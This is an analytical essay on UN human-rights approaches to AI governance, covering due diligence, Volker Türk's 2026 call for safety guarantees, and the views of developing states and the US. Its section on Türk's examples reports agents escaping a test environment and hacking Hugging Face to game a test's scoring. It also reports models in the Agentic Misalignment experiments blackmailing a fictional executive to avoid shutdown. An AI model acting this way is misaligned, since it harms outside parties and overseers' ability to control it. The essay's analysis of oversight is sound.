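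The Dutch government put much of its due diligence in place too late. It used a tool called System Risk Indication to detect benefit fraud until 2020, when a court stopped it because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. Two years later the government opened a public register of algorithms. It also introduced an impact assessment for algorithms and fundamental rights. The Working Group observes that most analysis of the harm from governments' AI has come after the harm occurred.

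Under the severity test, a company would put an engineered pandemic or human extinction at the top of its list of priorities, because both are extremely grave, affect whole populations and are irreversible. Likelihood is not one of the three criteria, so a developer cannot move such a harm down the list by calling it improbable. But the test only ranks harms by priority, and does not set a probability of catastrophe at which the company must stop.

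### Earlier reports and what came of them

The Office made part of this case in its 2021 report on the right to privacy in the digital age, a mainly legal analysis that the Council had requested in resolution 42/15. With its release, Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards were in place. She also wanted governments to ban applications that cannot comply with human-rights law.

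Bachelet's proposal did not lead to a general moratorium, but narrower versions of it had more success. The EU banned certain uses of AI in its AI Act, and in 2024 the General Assembly called on states to give up systems they cannot operate lawfully. Her proposal usefully corrects the idea that due diligence means filling in forms while sales continue, because she wanted sales to stop first. But the systems she had in mind threatened people through surveillance, profiling and automated decisions, and the missing safeguards were for those uses.

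The Working Group had a wider range of evidence for its 2025 report. More than 75 states, companies, civil-society groups and academics sent written submissions, and the experts held interviews and regional consultations. This evidence is good for showing which problems recur, but less useful for measuring how common they are, because respondents chose whether to take part. Some of the report's claims rest on a single submission. For example, the experts support the claim that companies use behavioural data to manipulate what people buy by citing the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil-society organisations that openly campaigned for more regulation of AI in its *Response to Call for Inputs* (2025).

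The experts report that the clothing company H&M reviews its AI products after launch, and that IBM improved a hiring tool by testing it with the people concerned. Both examples come from third parties' submissions. They show what a company might do, but not how much harm it prevented. However, the experts found in their consultations with business that many companies were still at an early stage of identifying how the AI they buy affects human rights, fourteen years after the Council endorsed the Guiding Principles.

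The Working Group is not quite consistent on prohibitions. It notes that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems, but then complains that current legislation sets no absolute limits. It probably means that when an agency's assessment finds serious harm from a system the Act permits, no rule fixes the point at which the agency must give the system up. Lyra Jakulevičienė, the group's chair, was clearer in the statement that ReliefWeb published. She wanted states to set red lines against AI for real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. A year later, the Office took up the group's concern about public purchasing in its own report.

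Sanchez-Graells (2025) notes in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that the Working Group dealt with organisations that buy AI rather than those that develop it. The Working Group also focused on "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks. The Office covered developers in a separate 2025 report on how technology companies can apply the Guiding Principles when they design and build AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*.

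Irene Khan's June 2026 report on free expression, her last after six years as the Council's expert, focuses more on power than on procedure. She argued that the convergence of state authority and the power of dominant technology companies has created a "crisis of expression", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*. She said free expression "has been privatised, monetised, manipulated, and unlawfully restricted" (quoted in Dawn, *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’*, 2026).

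Khan's claim is a political judgment, which is harder to test than a finding about one benefit system. If she is right, it is a problem for the due-diligence view, because the duty to protect depends on a government being willing to restrain companies. A government that benefits from companies' power over speech has a reason not to restrain them. That summer the Council ordered a further study of threats to free expression.

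Other experts have applied human-rights law to AI in their own fields, and many complain that regulators overlook particular groups. The UN expert on racism reviewed the existing human-rights standards and recommended how states should regulate AI to prevent racial discrimination (United Nations, 2024). Another United Nations report that year, by experts on people of African descent, found that public and private regulators systematically ignore the disproportionate harm digital systems do to this group. The UN Working Group on discrimination against women and girls made a similar complaint in 2026. OHCHR (2025) surveyed discrimination by data-driven systems across several sectors.

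The experts differ somewhat on what should be done. Cecilia Bailliet, the expert on international solidarity, proposed due diligence procedures that would involve the people affected by an AI system. Alexandra Xanthaki, the expert on cultural rights, thought that praise of AI as transformational had helped governments put off effective measures, and that governments must urgently set limits on companies that use AI for profit.

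### Who checks the assessment

The obvious objection to due diligence is that the organisation under assessment often writes the assessment. A vendor that wants to sell its scoring system and a ministry that has already announced the savings both have reasons to find the risks manageable. They can consult claimants, record their objections in the assessment and deploy the system anyway.

Several details in the Working Group's report support this worry. Spain's football league was fined for allegedly failing to carry out a data-protection assessment before it introduced biometric identification in stadiums. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data. Under the EU's AI Act, police and migration authorities do not have to list their high-risk systems in a public database, so outsiders may not learn that there are systems to assess. Some companies now use AI to screen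 their business partners for human-rights compliance and to meet reporting requirements, so a company could produce a due diligence report with almost no human involvement in writing it.

Supporters reply that this is due diligence done badly, and that they have proposed corrections. The Office wants independent audits, published assessments and regulators with powers to investigate. The Working Group also wants independent audits of AI systems, and cites New York City, which requires independent bias audits of AI that employers use in employment decisions.

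The reply is fair but incomplete. An independent audit makes it harder to hide a bad result, and publication gives journalists and lawyers information they can use. But an organisation that receives a bad audit can still decide to continue unless a regulator or a court has the power to stop it. The Office recommends enforcement powers for regulators in higher-risk settings, but leaves each government to create them.

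Self-assessment is a bigger problem with frontier AI. The welfare agency can at least list its claimants and predict what a wrong score will do to them. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and few people outside the developer have both the access and the expertise to check what the developer reports about it. The UN Global Compact acknowledges in its guide to due diligence for digital technologies that many technologies that make decisions independently are untested at scale, and that nobody yet fully understands their reliability and security risks.

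Frontier developers publish their own safety policies, but these mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. They seldom examine effects on the rights of particular groups, as a human-rights assessment would. A developer could honestly complete both kinds of assessment, find a serious danger it does not know how to remove, and still be free to release the model if no law gave anyone the power to block the release.

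## The view that human rights require guarantees that advanced AI is safe

In September 2026 Volker Türk went beyond his Office's advice on due diligence. He argued that a company that finds a grave danger in its own model should not decide whether the world takes the risk. His speech of 7 September contains his strongest language, including the call for "cast iron guarantees". Most of his practical demands are in an open letter he sent to governments and AI developers a week later.

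### How Türk came to warn of existential risk

In February Türk had ranked the dangers differently. UN News (2026), which interviewed him at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, summarised his view as being that inequity, bias and discrimination are the biggest human-rights risk from AI's rapid expansion. He called for human-rights impact assessments while companies design, develop and deploy their systems. He warned that developers who lack a deep understanding of social and ethical principles risk creating a "Frankenstein's monster".

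In September he told the Council that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" about existential risk, according to UNOG Newsroom's transcript. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement does not mention extinction, and its signatories disagree about a slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google signed it although he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

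Other insiders were blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the day after Türk's speech and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Another Anthropic employee, who stayed, put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%, as The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports. These are personal judgements, and they are much better evidence that some well-informed people are frightened than of how large the danger is.

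Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* pointed out that Türk did not tell the Council what form the danger might take. His letter of 14 September, "To protect human rights now and into the future, we must govern AI urgently", is more specific, and The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* gives the fullest account of it. Türk describes harms that have already occurred, such as discrimination, more powerful surveillance and disinformation campaigns that distort public debate. He then turns to AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little or no human supervision. For example, a water company might tell an agent to cut its costs, and the agent would read the maintenance records, rewrite the schedules and run the pumps. If it made a bad enough mistake, or an attacker took control of it, a city could lose its water.

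The letter warns that failures could leave whole populations without drinking water, heating or financial services, according to the Greek outlet Insider. Insider also reports Türk's claim that AI is eroding the safeguards against developing weapons of mass destruction. He writes that "all human rights are at risk" and names the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security.

In the letter, Türk uses "existential" loosely. His phrase "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives" covers far more than human extinction. This broader meaning makes his argument easier to support, because there is better evidence for large disruptions than for extinction.

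### What the letter demands

Türk wants companies to strengthen the controls they already have, including automated monitoring of how their models behave. He also wants them to share what they learn about effective safeguards and from safety incidents. If one developer discovers how its agents got out of a test, its competitors need to know because they may be running similar tests. Due diligence should incorporate safety standards that the whole sector agrees on, and companies should submit to what The Tribune calls "internal independent monitoring", which presumably means monitoring by a unit within the company that does not report to the people who build the models.

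Türk's most restrictive demand is that companies immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems. He asks for this as a precaution until research to make it safe is complete. The worry is that if a model designs and tests its successor, and the successor does the same, human staff will understand less of each generation, and a fault in one may pass unnoticed into the next. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The demand would restrict what companies do in their own laboratories before customers use the product, a stage the Council's resolutions have hardly addressed. But "limit" is vague. Developers already use their models to write code, some of it for training new models, so they would need to know which assistance is still permitted.

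The governments that host these companies, which Türk locates mainly in China and the United States, have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He asks these governments to:

- make human rights due diligence compulsory and continuous;
- have independent, technically competent people verify what AI agents can do, with access to the models, their documentation and the environments where developers test them;
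- require companies to report serious incidents, in testing as well as in deployment;
- let an independent body investigate such incidents at once, with full access;
- align their rules, so that competition between countries does not weaken them.

Türk also says that AI systems should not have legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and be sued in its own name. He wants responsibility to stay with identifiable human beings. If an AI agent had legal personality, its developer could argue that the agent was liable for the damage it caused. The agent would probably have no money, so the victims would get nothing.

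He also looks beyond the host states to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in May 2027. He welcomed the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies pace their work and admit outside evaluators, but he considers industry action an "urgently needed first step" that is "nowhere near sufficient".

The speech goes further than the letter by calling for red lines. Türk told the Council that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI and "those involved in its supply chains" must agree on them. The supply chains would include countries such as South Korea, which makes memory chips for AI, and the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines. Those governments could, at least in principle, put pressure on developers outside their territory. But Türk did not name any red lines. *UN rights chief warns how AI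 could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) describes the demand only as agreed limits on advanced AI. The press accounts of the letter mention neither red lines nor guarantees, and the closest they come to a prohibition is the limit on recursive self-improvement.

### The argument in steps

Türk did not set out his reasoning as a legal brief would. It can be put like this:

1. States must protect people from foreseeable threats to their rights, including threats from private companies.
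2. Frontier AI is a foreseeable threat of this kind, and the harm could be very grave.
3. Some of that harm could never be remedied.
4. Most of the people exposed to the risk have not consented to it.
5. Nobody may impose a grave and irreversible risk on people who have not consented to it, unless there is assurance in advance that the risk is acceptable and somebody who answers to those people has accepted it.
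6. Therefore assurance must come before a company builds or releases such a system, and no company may set the level of risk alone.

The duty to protect (1) is a legal premise. Few human-rights lawyers would dispute that it applies to a chemical plant that leaks into a river, but it is less clear that it covers a catastrophe that has never happened.

That frontier AI is a foreseeable threat (2) is a factual claim, and the most disputed step in the argument. A threat can be foreseeable without being likely, as when an engineer foresees that a dam may burst but doesn't expect it to. But it must be more than imaginable, or states would have a duty to guard against every conceivable disaster. Türk therefore needs evidence that the danger is real, and how much he needs depends on which danger he means.

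Premise (3), that some harm could never be remedied, is also a factual claim. It is true by definition for extinction and partly true for the failures the letter describes. A bank can compensate its customers for a week without access to their money, but nobody can compensate a patient who died because the hospital lost power. The premise doesn't make irreparable harm any more probable, and evidence that agents can disrupt a company's servers doesn't show that they could kill everyone.

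Nobody has asked the public for consent (4). Türk adds that the generation now entering adulthood will inherit the consequences of these decisions "without having had a say in them". The more sensible version of the consent requirement is that institutions which answer to the people at risk must make the decision. Literal consent from everyone would be impossible to obtain, since no government could approve a power station if everyone downwind had a veto, and people not yet born cannot agree to anything, including a decision not to build AI. The need for accountable institutions also explains why Türk writes that "no country can govern this technology alone". An American regulator answers to Americans, but a failure of an American system could harm people in Kenya. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, writes in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue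 on AI Governance* that the populations most exposed to the risks also have the least capacity to govern them.

The rule about imposing risk (5) is moral, and the conclusion depends on it. Türk states only part of it when he writes that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept". But delay also imposes risks. If AI could bring forward a cancer drug by two years, the patients who died during a two-year delay would not have consented to it, and their deaths would be as irreversible as any others. Türk acknowledges that billions of people already benefit from AI, but he too quickly rejects the industry's argument that safety protections slow down innovation, since his own limit on recursive self-improvement is meant to slow something down. A better reply would be that governments can end a delay as soon as the evidence is good enough, while nobody can undo an extinction.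 That reply persuades only people who already think the chance of catastrophe is more than negligible, so the argument still depends on the disputed facts.

A government could also accept only half of the conclusion. It could take the decision away from the company but then, to stay ahead of a rival country, approve a dangerous system without asking for any assurance that it was safe.

### Türk's two examples

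Türk warned the Council that AI is "too powerful" if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. His examples correspond to a real attack in July 2026 and to laboratory experiments from 2025.

The attack began as an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by The Decoder, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model "with reduced refusals", meaning that fewer harmful requests would be declined. The agents found a way out of the closed test environment and onto the internet. They concluded that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and broke into it. METR, which evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought that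 they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing answers. On either account, the agents pursued a good test result by means that OpenAI had not authorised.

This is strong evidence for some of the letter's demands. The victim was an outside company that had agreed to nothing, and OpenAI's containment failed even though it is among the best-funded developers in the world. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A company that discovers its part in an attack four days after the victim announces it cannot credibly be the only judge of whether its systems are under control, which directly supports compulsory reporting and outside investigation.

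The incident is much weaker evidence of an existential threat. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had aims beyond the test or could have caused deaths on a large scale. OpenAI had asked them to find and exploit security flaws, and a version that refuses more requests might have behaved differently. A sceptic could reasonably call it a laboratory accident. Anthropic disclosed that July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and it also said that the tests had been misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency. But people often misconfigure systems, and an assurance of safety that holds only when nobody makes a mistake is of little use.

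*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators, describes tests of 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email learned from the messages that an executive intended to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him in many of the runs, threatening to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

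So models from different developers sometimes chose a harmful act that nobody had asked for, in order to keep running. This counts against the idea that an AI system does only what its user tells it to. But the executive was fictional, and no model blackmailed a real developer. The researchers wrote the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid shutdown, and said they knew of no such case in actual use. The results therefore don't show how often this would happen in ordinary office work. A model may also have treated the situation as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. That would be a different fault from a settled drive to survive, though the harm to a real executive could be the same.

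Türk's phrase "too powerful" fits the Hugging Face attack better than the blackmail experiments, because the break-in took considerable skill and blackmail requires little more than access to email and compromising information. The July attack is mainly evidence of what agents can do, while the experiments are evidence of what models may choose to do under contrived pressure. The kind of catastrophe Türk fears would require a single system to have great ability and make harmful choices where nobody could stop it in time. The examples make serious damage by AI agents foreseeable, since some has already happened. They also give governments a reason to investigate the risk of extinction, but a government that already doubted that risk could reasonably continue to doubt it.

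### Three things a guarantee could be

The word "guarantee" could cover very different demands, although "cast iron" suggests that nothing can go wrong. Before selling an agent that runs electricity networks, a developer might have to show that the agent can never cause a blackout, that the chance of one is below an agreed figure, or only that the developer has carried out all the required checks.

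If a guarantee of safety means zero risk, no developer could give one. Bridges and aircraft don't meet that standard either, and an AI agent will face situations that its makers never imagined. A call for such guarantees is therefore in effect a call for a ban. Some campaigners would welcome a ban, and the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records an appeal to stop frontier AI everywhere. The demands in Türk's letter, as The Tribune lists them, do not include a general moratorium.

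He also doesn't expect perfection. In opening remarks transcribed by the United Nations, he compared AI with medicines. He said that new drugs go through clinical trials and regulatory review that can last 10 to 15 years, that many fail, and that "even with all these safeguards, mistakes can still happen". He then asked whether we are taking the same care with AI.

Drug regulation is a good model for proof to a stated standard. The manufacturer must produce specified kinds of evidence, and the regulator can block the drug's sale. For the electricity agent, a standard would have to define the failure (say, a blackout of more than a day in a city), the highest probability of it that the public should accept, and the evidence that would count. Somebody would have to choose that probability, and tests may not be able to establish a very small one. Testing AI can also endanger people who haven't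 agreed to the risk. Clinical trials use volunteers, but the test at OpenAI harmed a company that had no part in it. Some AI systems would therefore need some assurance of safety before they are tested, perhaps from stronger containment or from trials with weaker models.

A duty to follow a procedure is less demanding than a duty to guarantee safety. It requires the developer to assess the risks, admit outside experts, monitor the agent and report incidents. The developer may have met this duty even if the agent blacks out a city. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result. A surgeon, for example, meets an obligation of conduct by operating with proper care, even if the patient dies.

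Most of the letter's demands are procedural. The independent experts would verify what an agent can do. They might confirm that it can break into a power company's network, but nothing in the press accounts indicates that they could then stop its release. Two demands point towards a standard. Companies are to follow "agreed safety standards" and limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Türk leaves others to write the standards and decide when self-improvement is safe.

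Human-rights law partly supports Türk's use of the word "guarantees." The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists "minimum guarantees" for anyone accused of a crime, including time to prepare a defence and the right to question witnesses. These make a wrongful conviction less likely but do not rule it out. However, a convicted person can appeal, and a state can free and compensate an innocent prisoner. Türk's argument starts from harm that nobody could put right, for which a procedure that tolerates occasional errors is not enough. His letter mostly provides for a procedure, even though his premises call for proof to a standard.

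### The complaint that talk of extinction hides present harm

Many human-rights advocates distrust warnings about extinction, especially from the AI industry. In May 2023, more than 350 AI professionals signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) called this a "brutal double irony" because the signatories, who included the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were building the technology they warned about, and their companies had the power to make it benefit people or at least do no harm. Amnesty argued that companies should use human rights due diligence, a method the human-rights movement already had for this purpose.

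Other critics think the warnings compete with their own work. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* calls the growing influence of groups concerned with existential risk, many of them close to the billionaire-backed effective altruism movement, a threat to governance based on human rights. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* complains of "overblown AI discourse" and seeks to reclaim the term "AI safety" for social justice and human rights. It was written by digital-rights advocates who have campaigned for complete bans on some tools, such as facial recognition.

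Part of the complaint is about the companies' motives. When the heads of AI companies warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what they had to gain. The warning advertises how powerful their products are, and a large company can bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small competitor. Critics are right to be suspicious of any rules that these companies draft. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Türk is also an unlikely ally for the companies. He told the Council that delay "only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers", and the proposals in his letter would give outside investigators full access to their systems.

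The more serious part of the complaint is that a minister who spends a year negotiating over loss of control may spend less time on software that wrongly stops people's benefits. Türk himself said in February that discrimination and inequity were the larger problem. In September he responded by treating the problems together. His letter says "AI harms are not hypothetical", and he wants the term "AI safety" to include the active protection of people, communities and institutions. Some of his demands would address both kinds of problem. Always keeping responsibility with identifiable humans would help a family whose payments an AI agent has stopped, as well as the victims of a blackout. Other demands would address only one kind, since experts who check whether an agent can break into computer networks will not discover that a hiring tool discriminates against women, and an audit for bias would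 not have protected Hugging Face.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophe distract the public. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

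That is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about institutions. The participants gave their opinions soon after reading a few headlines, and a person can worry about two things without giving anything up. A UN office that is short of money has to choose which report its staff will write, and a legislature has a limited number of days in a session. The experiments did not measure the effect of either constraint. Nor did they measure whether lobbyists who talk about extinction get more meetings with ministers than lobbyists who talk about welfare claimants, which is closer to what Access Now fears.

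Some human-rights organisations already work on both kinds of harm. IHRB discussed them in *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?*, a commentary on the UN Secretary-General's stark remarks about AI to the Security Council in 2023. Its later submission to the Global Dialogue covers discrimination, surveillance and the right to a remedy, and calls for human oversight in "increasingly agentic AI contexts". IHRB insists on distinguishing three safeguards. Transparency gives outsiders information, accountability makes companies and states answer for harm, and human oversight is a check on a system while it runs.

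The attack on Hugging Face shows why the distinction is useful. OpenAI published a technical report afterwards, which was a form of transparency, but it could not undo the failure of human oversight while the agents were running.

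## The views of governments that put development first or reject a UN role

Governments would have to demand the guarantees Türk wants, but many have different complaints. Egypt, Bangladesh and China argue that most countries have too little AI and too little say in its rules. The United States, home to most of the companies Türk had in mind, argues that the UN should not govern AI at all.

### The case for development first

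The General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development describes development as a human right that entitles every person and all peoples to take part in it and benefit from it. Only the United States voted against the declaration. Under this right, a poor country can treat its lack of a technology as an injustice that others should help to end.

Suppose a district hospital in Bangladesh has an X-ray machine but no radiologist. Software could spot tuberculosis that nobody on the staff can recognise. If the hospital can't get the software, patients will die this year of a treatable disease. A government with many such hospitals can reasonably worry more about exclusion from AI than about a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows.

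El Balad presents the Council's October resolution as expressing an Egyptian view that AI must bring developing countries concrete benefits and must not widen the technological gap. Egypt and Bangladesh both belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The group made this argument at more length in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. Iraq, speaking for the group and China, said that AI could transform health, education and public services, but only under fair international rules that ensure equitable access, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

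Buying access to a foreign model would meet only part of this demand. Capacity building would train the hospital's staff to use the software and the ministry's engineers to check it. Technology transfer would let a firm in Dhaka adapt and maintain it, so the hospital would not depend on a foreign supplier. Cultural and linguistic diversity matters because a model trained mostly on English may misread a patient's account in Bengali. It also matters for safety, because a developer that tests only in English does not know whether its model will refuse a dangerous request in Bengali.

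China also argues that the UN should write the rules. When the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in July 2024, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that most countries, especially developing ones, did not yet have access to AI, according to Vedomosti's *Генассамблея ООН приняла резолюцию Китая по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2024). He called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", as Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports. Figures from a UN advisory body support his complaint about representation. The body found in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives, according to Mills's *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026).

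The right to development belongs to people, but technology transfer usually goes to governments and firms, which weakens the case. A ministry that receives image-recognition software for its hospitals may pass it to the police. Civil-society groups complained that the October resolution did too little about surveillance, and a government that wants AI for development has no obvious reason to correct that.

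### Why safety limits meet suspicion

Developing countries have seen a safety regime that favoured the countries already ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had already tested a nuclear weapon keep theirs, while every other member promised never to build one. India has always refused to join and calls the treaty discriminatory. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that the members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. If Mills' brief account is right, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway called in September 2026 for compulsory testing of frontier AI before deployment and raised the idea of an oversight body modelled on that agency. A government in Cairo or Delhi could fairly ask which countries would be allowed to keep the AI systems they already have.

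Limits on AI can favour the leading developers even when they apply equally to everyone. Suppose that proving a model safe costs $50 million. A company with a yearly revenue of $50 billion would spend a thousandth of that revenue, but a start-up in Cairo with $20 million could not enter the market. Restrictions that rich countries justify by their own security seem to outsiders to have a similar effect. In 2024 Fu objected to planned American curbs on investment in Chinese AI and said they could split the world's technical standards.

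The suspicion is reasonable about some limits and mistaken about others. A licensing scheme that approves existing models but demands costly proof from newcomers would keep today's leaders ahead. A ban on training anything more capable than today's best models would stop the leaders and let everyone else catch up. Türk's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement would work more like the ban, because only the most advanced companies are close to automating their own research.

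Open models pose a harder problem. Their developers publish them for anyone to download and modify, which is probably the cheapest form of technology transfer. Mills reports that in October 2026 China called for more cooperation on open-source AI so that developing countries could use frontier systems. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. This hardly matters for the hospital's X-ray software, but if a model could help someone make a pathogen, its developer would need assurance of its safety before publishing it.

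China puts development first but also supports limits. At the Security Council in September 2026 it called for restrictions and close cooperation on AI safety, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Fu said there that opposition to global rules helped some major powers try to keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". But Türk said that most frontier developers are in two countries, and China is one of them. Rules that preserved the present order would leave China near the top, so its claim to speak for the excluded is only partly convincing.

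### Where agreement ended in November 2026

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the American and Chinese resolutions on AI by consensus, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports. In 2026 a Russian draft on AI governance divided the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, on 24 November according to the Russian mission. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which is based on a UN press release, gives 47.

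Russia's draft resolution on AI supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that it affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI and called for technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty", a state's control over its own data and networks. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that it also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and excluded military uses. Under one clause, states should respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

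In a UN committee, Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for a Russian resolution on regulating AI, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the supporters wanted to build their digital future without a handful of states and corporations dictating to them. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to hide their opposition to technology sharing.

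The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there began. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate process. RAPSI reports that Russia had already removed the most contested passages during the negotiations.

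Procedure and sponsorship probably counted for a lot. Seven weeks earlier the Council, including its European members, had agreed by consensus to a text that also supported technology transfer and expressed concern about the concentration of AI. A year earlier the same committee had approved a resolution on digital technology for development by 174 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Most governments will support general language on development, but in November they divided over a draft that Russia had written and that opponents thought interfered with bodies that already had a mandate.

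Chumakov also overstated the result by presenting it as the will of the majority, because more states opposed the draft or abstained than voted for it. Zambia, which the draft was meant to help, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked the committee to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

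### The American case against a UN role

The United States set out its position most fully on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to AP. She objected to ceding authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and said the United States would instead work with like-minded nations.

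There are good reasons to worry about authoritarian influence. Each government has one vote at the UN, so North Korea's counts as much as Japan's. Americans can vote out a president whose AI rules they dislike, but they cannot remove a majority at the UN. A government that jails its critics may also use the word "safety" to justify controls on what a chatbot tells people about that government. The Russian draft illustrates the problem, since North Korea co-sponsored its clause on respecting human rights. An international inspectorate would create another problem, because its staff would need access to valuable and dangerous models and might come from rival states.

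Lovelace told the Assembly that the panel and the dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Lovelace also said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. A slow, expensive rule would do real damage if it kept useful systems from people who need them, including the patients in Bangladesh.

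But this criticism fits the panel poorly, because the panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report, and it cannot regulate anybody. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and two are American and two Chinese. Lovelace also called the selection opaque. Secretary-General António Guterres answered that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Ukraine gave Lovelace's complaint some support when it abstained over a Russian member whose ties to a state-owned bank it considered a conflict of interest. Britain responded to the same concern by urging the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

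Lovelace listed human rights among the UN's "core missions", alongside peace and humanitarian aid. On that view, the Council may properly examine whether a government's AI discriminates against people. The United States would presumably answer that Türk's red lines would regulate the technology itself. It had already left the Council in 2025, accusing it of bias against Israel, according to Citizen Digital, so its departure is weak evidence of its views on AI.

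The same is true of the vote on Türk's second term on 24 July 2026, six weeks before his warning about AI. The United States tried to postpone the vote and complained of a backroom deal. The country, which already owed the UN nearly $4 billion, threatened to reassess its funding and participation, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Human Rights Chief Wins Second Term Despite Opposition* (2026). The Assembly reappointed Türk by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions. The United Nations record shows that North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia voted with the United States. China voted for Türk, according to Reuters' *UN assembly approves four-year extension in mandate of rights chief*. Russia accused him of promoting Western interests. Several of the authoritarian governments Lovelace warned about opposed Türk's reappointment, so those governments evidently do not control the UN's human-rights office.

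### Harm across borders and duties under treaties

The strongest reply to the United States is Türk's point about consent, that a failed AI system can hurt people abroad who have no say in its regulation. If an American company's AI agent runs a Dhaka bank's payment system and fails, American cooperation with like-minded nations will not help the bank's customers unless Bangladesh is one of those nations.

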